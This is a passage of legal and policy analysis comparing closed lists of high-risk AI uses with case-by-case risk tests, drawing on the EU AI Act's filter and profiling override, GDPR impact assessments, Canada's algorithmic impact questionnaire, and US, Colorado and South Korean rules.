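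In its impact assessment for the proposal, the European Commission warned that member states might interpret and apply the new law very differently without some coordination at EU level. It therefore proposed a board of national authorities in addition to the list. Lawmakers who chose a general test could create the same kind of board, but it would have more to coordinate.

### Leaving most systems alone

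The Commission wanted heavy duties to apply only where the risk justified them, and it expected 5–15% of AI systems to be high-risk. The draft guidelines also claim that a closed list avoids unnecessary burdens for most systems even within the eight areas.

A general test, like a list, could classify only a small share of systems as high-risk, but it would require more work from providers of harmless systems to show that theirs fall outside the category. With a list, the provider of the staff forecasting software can check that its product does not select, evaluate or manage individual workers. Under a general test, it would have to consider whether bad forecasts could cause people to lose shifts and income, then keep a record of its reasoning in case an authority disagreed.

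This benefit depends on how narrowly lawmakers define each entry, since one as broad as "all software used in employment" would exclude few systems in that area.

### Who decides which harms are grave

The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, adopted the list together after both had argued over what should be on it. In 2020 Parliament proposed including financial trading, taxation and political campaigns. The Commission left trading out of its proposal because detailed rules already governed it, and left out political campaigns because it thought other planned laws would cover them. The final list still includes systems meant to influence elections. In a compromise text (Council of the EU, 2021), governments rewrote Article 6 and added digital infrastructure, which is also on the final list.

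Critics, including the law professor Martin Ebers, object that this process produced a political compromise without an empirical basis. The Commission's own account partly supports them. It acknowledged that representative evidence of harm from AI was scarce because nobody had been collecting it systematically. The Commission did work methodically, starting from a technical catalogue of 132 AI applications and other sources, and considering how severe the possible harm was, how many people it might affect, whether they could avoid the system and whether the damage was reversible. These are sensible questions, but answering them without good data involves a lot of guesswork, and negotiators then changed the result.

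Defenders of the list can reply that a general test does not supply the missing data. A provider deciding whether its hiring tool posed a "significant risk" would know more about that tool than any legislator, but it would have no better evidence about the harm such tools do across the economy. Even with excellent evidence, it would have to make a value judgement. Suppose a study found that a tool wrongly rejects 2% of applicants and that human recruiters wrongly reject 3%, but that the tool's mistakes fall mostly on people over 50. Whether that risk is significant depends on how much unequal treatment matters compared with the total number of mistakes, and someone has to decide that because further measurement cannot settle it.

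Under a general test, an employee of the provider would first decide whether a system is high-risk, and the provider would save money if the answer were no. An official and then a judge might review that decision later, perhaps after a recruitment tool had ranked a million applicants. Voters cannot remove the employee or the judge, and the employee's reasoning may never become public. By contrast, members of Parliament voted openly for the list's recruitment entry, before the duties applied to anyone. People who think the entry is too broad or too narrow know which text to campaign against.

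This reply is a good defence of having legislators make the value judgement, but it doesn't show that they made it well. Negotiators may add or drop a use because of lobbying or as part of a bargain over something else, and they don't have to justify each entry as a judge justifies a ruling. Legislators could also make some of the value judgements while adopting a test, for example by stating in the law that unequal treatment of older applicants always counts as serious harm. Each such statement would leave less for providers and judges to decide and make the test more like a list.

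## The case for judging each system on its own facts

Visa software, like hiring tools, can vary in risk even when the use is the same. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has software that sorts visitor visa applications from abroad and approves the eligibility of routine ones, but never refuses anyone. Another government might buy software that rejects applicants before an officer has seen the file. The EU's list entry on examining visa applications would cover both, while a case-by-case test could treat the second as much more dangerous.

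### Why a use is a rough measure of risk

Ebers (2024) argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's list does not really classify systems by risk. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Both depend on facts that a list entry leaves out, such as how often a system makes mistakes and whether anyone catches them. An entry describes a typical case, so it is likely to misclassify atypical systems.

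Some of these mistakes lead to over-regulation. Ebers cites tools that find duplicates in a dataset or improve the language of a text, which may fall under a list entry because of where people use them. The visa office's tool for spotting duplicate scans is one such tool. Its provider can try to use the Act's filter to remove it from the high-risk category, but has to document the reasons. Ebers also objects that simple, predictable software gets the same label as a machine-learning system whose behaviour is hard to foresee, so a provider can't get a lower classification by choosing the safer design.

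Other mistakes leave people unprotected. Health software that does not legally count as a medical device may fall outside the high-risk category even if it affects patients' bodies or mental health. A general test could cover it, because classification would depend on the harm rather than the product's legal status.

Ebers also argues that the law should weigh benefits. People accept risks to gain something, and they lose out when a useful system goes unused. For example, an opaque neural network may diagnose a disease more accurately than a program whose reasoning a doctor can follow. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer justify some risks by the medical benefit, but Ebers finds no clear equivalent in the AI Act. The Commission must consider benefits when it adds a use to the list of high-risk uses, but only as one factor among many.

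This argument is stronger against bans than against the high-risk label. A very useful diagnostic system can still do great harm if its training data are poor, and its usefulness is no reason to skip checking the data. Benefits matter to classification mainly when the cost of complying with the high-risk duties would keep a good product off the market.

Ebers also argues that fundamental rights do not fit easily on a scale of risk, and that an analysis that averages harm across society may dismiss a grave wrong to one person. This is also a problem for case-by-case tests. He wants the Commission to use its guidelines and its powers to amend the list so that classification follows evidence more closely, but he does not propose abolishing the list. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body with an interest in lighter duties, supported the research.

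### From circumstances to a category

Anyone who wants to judge systems individually has to explain how to get from a pile of facts to an answer. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, borrow a method from research on climate change. They divide risk into four components and illustrate them with software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend:

- Hazard is the source of possible harm, such as incomplete training data or a model that nobody can interpret.
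- Exposure is what the hazard could damage, including the defendant's liberty and the right to a defence.
- Vulnerability is whatever makes people more likely to suffer, such as poverty, or a judge's poor grasp of statistics.
- Response is the set of safeguards already in place, such as a rule against using postcodes that reveal ethnic background.

Each component consists of more specific factors, which can add up, worsen one another or trigger one another. Biased data, for example, do more damage in an opaque model than in a transparent one, where a lawyer might notice the bias and have it corrected. The assessor also considers risks from outside the system, such as unclear rules on liability, and risks that regulation creates, such as the loss of a tool that was better than its replacement.

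The assessor then estimates likelihood, mainly from the hazards and the safeguards, and severity, from the hazards, what they threaten and how vulnerable people are. A matrix converts the two estimates into one of the AI Act's four levels:

| Severity | Likelihood 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Limited | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
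| Serious | Minimal | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Moderate | Minimal | Limited | High | High | High |
| Light | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | High | High |
| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | Limited |

The lines in this matrix depend on judgment, and Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that someone else might move a moderate harm with a 20–40% likelihood from limited to high risk. The top left corner is more troubling because a major harm with a 15% chance of happening counts only as a limited risk, which few people would accept for a wrongful imprisonment. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, suggest judging severity first and probability only afterward. They read the Act this way because its list covers uses that could do severe harm, and its filter then removes some systems that are unlikely to do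 so.

The matrix gives only a provisional answer. Novelli and colleagues next ask whether the resulting duties would sacrifice too much of whatever the system is meant to achieve. They use a formula adapted from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

W = (I × A) ÷ (C × B)

I is how much the duties interfere with the system's purpose. It is 16 for a ban, 4 for high-risk duties, 2 for limited-risk duties and 1 for minimal-risk treatment. A is the general importance of that purpose. C is how much it matters in this case to protect the right under threat, and B is the general importance of that right. A result between 1 and 4 is acceptable. The duties are too lenient if the result is below 1, and they interfere far more than the protection justifies if it is above 4.

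Novelli and colleagues consider banning the reoffending software and give the ban a score of 16. They multiply this by 4, the weight they give public safety, to get 64. They rate the general importance of criminal culpability (the principle that people answer for their own guilt) at 4 and the importance of protecting it in this case at 4, which multiply to 16. Dividing 64 by 16 gives 4, so the ban is just acceptable. If protecting culpability mattered half as much in this case, the result would be 8 and the ban would be unacceptable.

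With the same numbers, however, replacing the ban with the much milder high-risk duties gives 16 ÷ 16, or 1, which is also within the acceptable range. The formula can therefore rule out a category without determining which of the remaining ones should apply. Here, those range from prohibiting the software to allowing its sale with a CE mark.

Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that EU law does not assign numbers to rights. Their method is valuable mainly because assessors have to write down each judgement, so that others can dispute it. They also concede that such detailed assessments could confuse firms, deter investment in the short run and lead to different answers in different countries. The Commission could limit these problems by specifying the main risk factors for each area and the general weight of each right, which would make the test more like a rule but still leave national authorities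 to judge particular systems.

### "Likely to result in a high risk"

European organisations have applied a general test of risk since 2018. Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an impact assessment before an organisation uses personal data in a way that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The article lists a few cases that always qualify, such as large-scale monitoring of public places, and national lists add others. In all other cases, the organisation decides for itself whether a high risk is likely, considering the nature, scope, context and purposes of what it plans to do.

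In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities issued guidelines with nine criteria. Their rule of thumb is that meeting two of the nine usually calls for an assessment, although one may sometimes be enough. An organisation that meets two and still considers the risk low may skip the assessment if it records its reasons. If an EU government used software like IRCC's, it might answer as follows:

| Criterion | Visa-sorting software |
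|---|---|
| Evaluating or scoring people | Yes, it sorts their applications |
| Automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Arguable, since it approves eligibility but an officer makes the final decision |
| Systematic monitoring | No |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Arguable, since applications contain financial and family details |
| Large scale | Yes |
| Matching or combining datasets | Arguable, since it draws on several sources |
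| Vulnerable people | Probably, since applicants have little power against the state |
| Innovative technology | Arguable, since the method is old but the application is fairly new |
| Preventing people from exercising a right or using a service | Arguable, since it refuses nobody but affects how officers handle each file |

Because the system clearly meets two criteria, the government must normally do an assessment and need not settle the five arguable ones. Published criteria make a vague test much easier to apply in a case like this. Judgement matters more when a system clearly meets only one criterion and the rest are arguable.

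Counting criteria still leads to over-inclusion, though. The tool for duplicate scans also handles large amounts of data about people with little power, so it meets two criteria even though its task is clerical. The visa office would have to do the assessment or explain in writing why not, much as a provider does under the AI Act's filter. Over-inclusion is less burdensome here because Article 35 requires only an assessment.

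A contextual test can catch risks that a rule covering only large systems would miss. A secondary school in Skellefteå, Sweden, tried out facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils. In 2019, after the trial had ended, the data protection authority fined the municipality's school board 200,000 kronor. Among other breaches, it found the board's assessment of the risks inadequate. The trial was small, but it used sensitive biometric data and a new technology to monitor children who depended on the school.

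### Canada's questionnaire

Canada has gone further in turning the facts about a system into a number. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since April 2019, covers only software that federal institutions use to make administrative decisions about people or related assessments. Before launching a system, an institution must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page describes.

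The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data can contribute 55 points and questions about the impact on people 52, while the type of decision counts for only 8. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, ask about precautions such as consultation, testing and audit trails. If the institution earns at least 80% of the points for precautions, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level:

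| Impact level | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little to no impact |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate impact |
| III | 51–75% | High impact |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high impact |

A system that scores 95 points for risk, or 56%, is at level III. Enough precautions lower its score to 80.75, or 48%, which moves it to level II. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV, so the change in level affects who decides.

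The test looks at each system separately, but officials fixed the questions, points and thresholds in advance, so in Kaplow's terms it is largely a complex rule. Regulators can therefore consider the particular system, which is much of what critics of lists want, without leaving the law's content open until afterward. Only how to answer the questions remains open.

IRCC's visa software was rated level II. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined the published assessment and a review by Canada's National Research Council. The department reported that the software would have "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms, because it only sorts applications and makes positive findings on eligibility. Officers make every refusal, and the department does not show them the software's analysis. The reviewers praised the decision-tree model for its transparency but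 suggested trying more complex models. IRCC kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

Das and colleagues contrast this with what applicants wrote on Reddit. Some were trying to work out why an officer had refused them, and others described waiting for months. One pregnant woman feared her parents would not get visas in time for the birth. "Little to no impact" would sound absurd to these applicants. But these discussions made up only about 5% of some 3,200 posts, and people with problems are presumably more likely to post. The study does not show that the software caused any refusal or delay.

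The department and the applicants disagree partly about what to compare. The department asked what the software adds to a process in which officers already refuse people, while the applicants were describing the whole process. Even to answer the department's question, an assessor would need data on waiting times, because approving routine files quickly might free officers to deal with difficult ones sooner, or it might leave difficult applicants at the back of the queue.

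One generous answer will rarely change a system's level. The average risk question is worth 2.6 points and each level spans about 42 points, so a system in the middle of level II would need roughly eight wrong answers of average weight to end up in the wrong level, though a system near a threshold might need only one.

The instructions also tell institutions to choose the lowest-scoring option if they do not know an answer. A department that has not investigated a risk can therefore get a lower score than one that has investigated and found a problem. Giving unknown answers the highest score would give departments a reason to investigate, but it would also overstate the risk of systems at an early stage, when much is still unknown.

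Evidence about how consistently institutions use the questionnaire is limited. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary inquiry, reports seven published assessments by December 2023. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that manages a claims workload show a score of 30 and level I, so the tool needed no peer review or notice to the people affected. Scassa observes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that assessments are supposed to be on the government's open data portal, but only some are.

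The federal register of AI systems is not much help in finding missing assessments. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 systems in the register, but 86% were for internal use and many probably did not need an assessment. Comparing that total with the number of published assessments would therefore exaggerate any failure to comply.

### Who makes the assessment, and when

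Gasiola and colleagues call self-serving assessment "risk hacking" and show that the AI Act's definition of risk leaves a lot of room for it. Suppose visa software wrongly holds back one application in 10,000. An assessor could accurately call the harm very unlikely, because the probability for each application is 0.01%. But if the software handles 200,000 applications a year, it will wrongly hold back about 20 people, so it is almost certain to harm someone. An assessor who counts only harms already observed also has a reason not to look for any.

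Other frameworks share Canada's reliance on questionnaires. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (2023), a survey of existing frameworks, found that they depend mainly on assessors' subjective answers to questions and checklists. A closed list also relies on self-classification, but an outsider can check what a product is for more easily than how likely it is to cause harm.

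Defenders of case-by-case tests reply that the law can require assessors to disclose how they reached their conclusions. Canada requires institutions to publish their results, and systems at level II and above need a peer review. Outsiders could criticise IRCC's answer about rights only because the department had published it. Published criteria can also leave assessors fewer choices, for example by requiring them to estimate harm over a year and across everyone affected. Gasiola and colleagues would ask for estimates under several interpretations, so that a firm could not pick only the one that suits it best.

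The quality of the documents limits how well these safeguards work. Das and colleagues found that only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long written explanation, and that much of the supporting material, including material on bias testing, is not public.

Checking the answers also takes expertise. In Canada, a department can ask the Treasury Board Secretariat, the central body that oversees the directive, for help with the questionnaire. A European market surveillance authority would have to deal with many private providers, and its staff would need to understand both error rates and fundamental rights. With standard questions, they could check specific answers without repeating the entire assessment, but they would still need to recognise a bad answer. Canada's experience with its own departments is weak evidence of how well the method would work with firms that would save money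 by getting a lower score.

Another objection is that answers come too late. Advance rulings would meet it by settling a system's classification before launch, as a licence does. The GDPR partly does this by requiring an organisation to consult the authority before going ahead if its assessment shows a high risk that it cannot reduce. The authority normally has eight weeks to give written advice. But an organisation that wrongly decides it does not need an assessment never consults the authority, so a useful system of rulings would also have to cover doubtful classifications. It would also need enough staff to issue rulings quickly.

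Advance rulings do less for people like the visa applicants, who may live abroad and have no money for a lawyer. Under a list, someone acting for them need only show that the software examines visa applications. Under a general test, they might have to prove how often it makes mistakes, using data that only the government has. Requiring the government to publish and justify its classification would reduce this disadvantage. Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019), in its 2023 version, requires institutions to explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them. Applicants can use that recourse against the visa decision, but the directive gives them no procedure for arguing that the software belongs at level III. It also leaves the Treasury Board to decide what happens to an institution that breaks the rules.

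## Lists with exceptions and tests with presumptions

Several legislatures have combined lists of uses with case-by-case tests. Such a law may let courts extend a list to similar uses, let providers take harmless systems off it, or adopt a general test and presume that certain uses meet it.

### Lists that courts can extend

In *Catalogs*, Parchomovsky and Stein (2015) argue that the usual division into rules and standards leaves out a third kind of legal command, the catalog, which is an open list that courts may extend only to things of the same kind as the named examples. They illustrate this with a ban on leaving a dog, a cat "or another pet" unattended in a parked car. A court cannot acquit someone who left a dog, whatever the circumstances, so the named examples work like a rule. The court can extend the ban to hamsters if people ordinarily keep them as pets, but not to an alligator,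 even if someone has adopted one and it suffers in the heat as much as a dog would.

A judge applying a standard would ask whether protecting alligators would reduce cruelty to animals, while a judge applying a catalog asks only what dogs and cats have in common and whether alligators share it. American courts have reached some surprising results this way. In the District of Columbia, prosecutors charged a man with using a dangerous weapon after he injured his wife by hitting her head against a toilet bowl. The court held that a fixed object did not belong with the statute's examples, which included pistols, knives, razors and knuckledusters, although it accepted that the injuries could be just as serious. In Hawaii, a law against giving minors acetone, toluene "or any other substance" that intoxicates did not cover alcohol and tobacco, because the named substances were industrial solvents.

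Parchomovsky and Stein approve of this restraint. The legislature doesn't have to foresee every case, judges cannot substitute their own policy for the legislature's, and people whose conduct matches a named example know how the law will treat it. Each decision also adds an example, which should make the next case easier to decide.

An AI law could use the same form by covering "recruitment, credit scoring, university admissions and similar uses". In all three, software helps someone decide whether a person gets something important, so a court could add a program that screens tenants for landlords. It could hardly add the companion chatbot, however harmful, because the chatbot doesn't help anyone make such a decision. A catalog therefore lets courts fill omissions close to the named examples, but a new kind of danger is likely to remain outside it.

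The EU's whole list of high-risk uses would make a poor catalog because its items, which include polygraphs, water supply, cheating in exams and attempts to influence elections, have almost nothing in common except that they could do serious harm. A judge who extended the list on that basis would be applying a general test of risk. *The Association Game* (Ziemnick, 2025) notes that judges have trouble finding the common theme in a list and that some scholars suspect them of using the search for one to bring in their own views.

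The items on even a short list can share more than one feature. American bankruptcy law does not release people from debts that arise from fraud, embezzlement, larceny or "defalcation" by someone entrusted with money. The first three all involve bad faith, but they also all cause a loss to a victim, so whether "defalcation" covers a trustee who loses money through carelessness depends on which feature counts. In 2013 the Supreme Court chose bad faith. Parchomovsky and Stein agree, but they need the purpose of the provision to defend that choice, so a catalog does not entirely free courts from considering policy. A separate catalog for each area of the EU's list, with examples that closely resemble one another, would leave less room for argument.

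Some lists leave almost no room for judgment. The American Clean Air Act lists nearly 200 pollutants and also covers substances that contain a listed chemical as part of their structure, so a chemist can determine whether a new compound is covered. An AI law could similarly cover any product that performs a listed task as one step in a larger process. Coverage would then depend on how the product works rather than on how much it resembles something already on the list.

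EU lawmakers chose a closed list instead, but they allowed providers to take some systems off it.

### The four conditions of the filter

Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. This exception, the filter, applies if the system meets any one of four conditions. It is available only for the uses in Annex III, so the maker of a lift or a medical device cannot rely on it. The European Commission gives examples for each condition in its draft guidelines:

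| The system is intended to | Example that may qualify | Example that does not |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Perform a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| (b) Improve the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| (c) Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing finished benefit checks with earlier ones for quality control | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
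| (d) Perform a preparatory task | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in a particular case |

A procedural task can be narrow even if the system performs it in the middle of an assessment. The Act's preamble lists examples such as turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting documents into categories and detecting duplicates. The Commission would exclude any system that scores or ranks its inputs, because a score influences an official's opinion of a file before the official reads it.

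Condition (b) requires that a person has finished the work and reached a result. The system may then make the result clearer or check it for mistakes, but may not reverse it or change anyone's rights or economic position. The Commission emphasizes that lawmakers chose the word "improve" over "review". A program that polishes the wording of a visa refusal letter could therefore qualify, but not one that rereads the file and suggests granting the visa.

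Condition (c) allows a system more influence than the other three do. The system can compare a finished decision with earlier ones, and a person may change the decision as a result, but that person must re-examine what the original decision-maker considered together with the comparison. The Commission expects the system to explain the discrepancy, because a warning alone that a decision is unusual would not give the reviewer enough to work from.

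Under condition (d), a preparatory task must come before the assessment and have very little effect on it. Indexing, searching and linking files are the usual examples. The Commission distinguishes general information from a view about a particular case. Software that finds the law on housing benefit for an official is preparatory, but software that tells the official whether a particular family qualifies is not.

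Requiring a human to approve the output does not by itself satisfy any of the conditions. Human involvement counts only as evidence of what task the system performs. Dividing a product into small parts does not help either. If one module extracts facts from CVs, another compares them with the job description and a third orders the results, the Commission would assess the three as one system, even if the first would be exempt on its own. It would treat AI agents that work together towards a listed purpose in the same way. A module keeps its exemption only if it is separable and does not feed into the decision.

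### The override for profiling

A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the list, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from data protection law, and the Commission divides that definition into three elements. The processing must be automated, it must use personal data, and its purpose must be to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, health, reliability or likely behaviour. AI systems always meet the first, so the provider has to consider only the other two.

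A system profiles people only if it uses personal data to evaluate them. A program that groups people by age or height does not necessarily do this, and the purpose of the grouping may matter. Customs software that assesses a shipment's risk from its routing and container number evaluates goods, so it does not profile anyone.

The person profiled need not be the applicant. The Commission describes a system that checks whether a company's hiring decisions depart from its usual pattern and also evaluates the recruiters who conducted the interviews. The check alone might meet condition (c), but the system stays high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. The Commission would accept a similar check on benefit decisions that does not assess staff performance. Providers may find this distinction hard to maintain, since a report showing that one official's decisions are often unusual can easily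 be used as evidence in that official's annual appraisal.

The override makes the filter easier to apply to many products, because most software that scores, ranks or predicts people's behaviour will fail at this step. It is also crude, because a profiling system stays high-risk even if its predictions are accurate and hardly affect the decision.

### From "significant risk" to four conditions

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified every listed use as high-risk, without exception. In their negotiating position of December 2022, national governments proposed an exception for systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to cause a significant risk.

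In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed combining the list with a more open, case-by-case test and a form of advance review. A listed system would count as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm, judged by the severity, intensity, probability and duration of its effects and the number of people it could affect. A provider that thought its system did not pose such a risk would have to notify a national authority, which would have three months to object.

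In September 2023, more than 100 civil society organisations argued that companies should not decide whether the law applied to them, because they had a financial interest in the answer, and that companies would classify similar systems differently. The organisations wanted lawmakers to return to the 2021 text. Technology companies and their trade associations worried instead that a list without an exception would burden software that did little more than office work.

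Negotiators replaced the open test with specific conditions in the final talks that autumn. In October, Parliament's legal service criticised an early version because it still left much to developers' judgement and could produce legal uncertainty. The negotiators kept the conditions, added the override for profiling and reached a political agreement in December. The provider no longer had to wait for an authority to review its reasoning, but it had to record that reasoning and enter the system in a public database.

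Replacing "significant risk" with four conditions addressed only part of the civil society objection. Providers still judge their own systems, but outsiders can check a claim about a system's task more easily than an estimate of harm.

### Does the filter still contain a test of risk?

The opening sentence of Article 6(3) still contains the words "significant risk", but the European Commission states in paragraph 88 of its draft guidelines that there is "no separate or independent assessment" of risk besides the four conditions. A system that meets one of them may leave the high-risk category even if some risk remains, while a system that meets none must stay in it, however safe it is.

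On this reading, the filter is close to a rule in Kaplow's sense. Lawmakers decided in advance which kinds of task are harmless enough, and the provider only has to decide whether its system performs one of them. Canadian officials rated their visa-sorting software as having only a moderate impact, but under the EU filter it would almost certainly remain high-risk because it assesses whether applicants are eligible. The provider could not change that classification by showing that the software rarely makes mistakes.

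The Article could also be read to make meeting one of the conditions necessary but not sufficient for the exemption. Its first sentence exempts systems that pose no significant risk, and under its second, that exemption applies where a system meets one of the conditions. The provider would then have to show both that the task is narrow or preparatory and that the system poses no significant risk. Otherwise, it is hard to see why lawmakers kept the first sentence. The exception also limits rules that protect fundamental rights, and the Commission accepts that such exceptions should be interpreted narrowly.

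The Commission can reply that the first sentence explains the purpose of the conditions. According to the draft guidelines, systems that meet them *typically* do not influence decisions materially. Rule-makers usually reason this way when they accept a few mistakes in exchange for clarity. The Act also empowers the Commission to change the conditions, a power it would need less if every provider already had to check for significant risk in each case. The required assessment fits this reading too, since the provider must explain which condition applies but need not estimate the probability or severity of harm.

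The Commission's reading fits the Article's structure better, but applying the filter still requires more judgement than the denial of a separate risk assessment suggests. The same paragraph tells providers to interpret the conditions in light of whether the system materially influences the decision. Whether a task is "narrow" or "preparatory", and whether human review is "proper", are also matters of degree. Two providers might agree that a program only searches case files but disagree about whether the order of its search results influences the official who reads them.

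The two readings give different results when a system performs a simple task badly. Suppose a program only sorts visa documents into folders, but puts one in 50 into the wrong applicant's file. The program could be exempt under paragraph 88, because the task is procedural whether or not the program does it well. The opposing reading would require the provider to consider what happens to the people whose documents go missing.

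The European Commission may still revise paragraph 88. In late October 2026 its help page for the Act offered only the draft. The consultation had closed on 23 July after an extension, and the Commission promised the final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), an article by Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software.

### Applying the filter to two products

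The visa office's tool for spotting duplicate scans is on the list if it helps officials examine visa applications. It probably meets condition (a), because the preamble mentions duplicate detection and the Commission's example includes a system that detects and marks exact duplicate attachments in visa files. The tool uses personal data but does not evaluate anyone, so the override for profiling does not apply.

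Two details could still change the answer. The Commission's example concerns *exact* duplicates, which a computer can find by comparing files. The visa office's tool is trained to recognise two scans of the same paper even when they differ in angle or brightness, so it can mistake two similar documents for the same one. This makes errors more likely, but on the Commission's reading the task is no less procedural.

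The exemption also depends on what the tool does with a suspected duplicate. If it marks the scan and leaves both copies in the file, an official can notice a mistake. If it hides or deletes one, the official may decide the application without seeing an essential document. The Commission would deny the exemption to a system that filters out or hides documents, so the provider may have to change the design to qualify. That is a useful incentive, because marking a duplicate is safer than deleting it and probably costs little more.

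The tool that ranks job applicants does not qualify for an exception. A ranking is a value judgement about the applicants, so the task is not narrow and procedural. The tool gives the recruiter a specific evaluation of each person, so the task is not preparatory either. It works before the recruiter has decided anything, so it neither improves a finished result nor compares one with past decisions. Even if the tool met one of these conditions, it would still be disqualified because it profiles applicants.

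The provider could sell a simpler product that only copies each applicant's qualifications from a CV into a standard form. That product might well qualify for the exemption, since turning unstructured text into structured data is another of the preamble's examples. It would lose it if the provider sold the product as the first stage of the ranking tool.

### What an exempt provider must record

When a provider relies on the filter, neither the provider nor the deployer has to meet the duties for high-risk systems. Article 6(4) still requires the provider to document its assessment before launch and register the system in an EU database. According to the draft guidelines, the provider should use the assessment to describe the system's intended purpose, explain why its use is on the list, identify the condition that applies and explain why the system does not profile anyone. A market surveillance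 authority can request the assessment at any time. If the authority disagrees with the classification, it can require the provider to make the system comply with the high-risk duties, and it can fine a provider that used the filter to avoid them.

These two duties make the list work as a presumption. A system with a listed use counts as high-risk until the provider gives a reason why it should not, and the provider must be able to defend that reason later. Unlike Parliament's proposal of June 2023, the final Act does not require the provider to get permission before going ahead.

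In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish registration for exempt systems and keep only the written assessment. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected because, as the National Law Review (2026) reported, they wanted to keep registration for public accountability. Lawmakers largely agreed. The Digital Omnibus, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left Articles 6(3) and 6(4) unchanged and kept registration, which its preamble calls "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability.

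It did shorten the form by deleting two items: a short summary of why the provider considered the system not to be high-risk, and a list of the member states where the system was available. The provider must still state which condition it relies on, so a journalist or a rival firm can learn that a recruitment product is exempt as a "narrow procedural task" but cannot see why the provider thinks so. The change saves the provider little work, since it has to write the full explanation anyway.

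Article 49 of the Act (European Union, 2024) puts exempt systems used in law enforcement, migration or border control in a section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Entries there omit the condition that the provider relies on and the summary of its reasons. After the Omnibus, the entry for the visa office's duplicate tool would contain little more than the provider's details, the product's name, its purpose and whether it is still on the market. An official who wanted to know why the tool was exempt would have to request the assessment, and an applicant whose documents had disappeared could not see the entry.

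### Presumed uses in the American federal government

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which governs American federal agencies' own use of AI. Under its general definition, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum also lists purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as controlling the safety-critical functions of dams and electrical grids.

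An agency may conclude that a system with a listed purpose does not meet the general definition of high-impact, but it must document that conclusion. A system whose purpose is not on the list is still high-impact if it meets the definition. The American list therefore saves agencies work in familiar cases while keeping unfamiliar ones subject to the definition. In the EU, a use missing from Annex III is high-risk only if it falls under the product rules.

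The general definition is narrower than the EU's in another respect. A hiring manager might read every application and treat the software's ranking as one consideration among several. Under the EU filter, the ranking would keep the system high-risk, but an American agency could argue that the ranking was not a *principal* basis for the decision. The agency that wants to use the software also classifies it, so an official who finds the duties inconvenient has a reason to accept that argument.

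An agency's chief AI officer can also waive particular duties, for example if complying would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer has to explain the waiver in writing and report it to the budget office. The system is still classified as high-impact, but the waived duties no longer apply to it. The EU's filter, by contrast, removes either nearly all the duties or none.

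### Colorado's "consequential decisions"

Colorado's 2024 law on private-sector AI combined a general test with a short list of fields. As passed, it defined a high-risk system as one that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". A decision was consequential if it had a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a consumer could get any of eight things: education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. At a special session in August 2025, legislators postponed the law's start to June 2026 while they argued over how to revise it.

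This approach focuses on how the software affects a decision rather than on what the provider intended. A factor was "substantial" if it was generated by an AI system, assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome. The applicant-ranking tool would clearly have qualified. A general assistant that a recruiter used to choose between candidates might also have qualified, although the law conditionally excluded chat software.

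Colorado borrowed two of the EU's four conditions almost word for word. It excluded systems that perform narrow procedural tasks and systems that detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement. It did not copy the conditions on improving finished work and preparing an assessment, perhaps because software that did only those things would rarely be a substantial factor anyway. It also did not include an override for profiling or require firms to register systems they considered exempt.

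Developers and deployers had to classify their systems themselves, and only the state's attorney general could enforce the law. The attorney general would ordinarily have had to prove that a system was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. A firm with a borderline system therefore had less reason to comply than a European provider, which must be able to justify its exemption from the start.

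### South Korea's "high-impact" AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, classifies a system as "high-impact" only if it belongs to a listed field, such as energy, drinking water, medical devices, transport or the evaluation of school pupils, and can significantly affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. The list thus limits where the general test applies, and a firm whose software is in a listed field can still argue that it has no significant effect. In the EU, by contrast, a listed use makes a system high-risk unless an exception applies.

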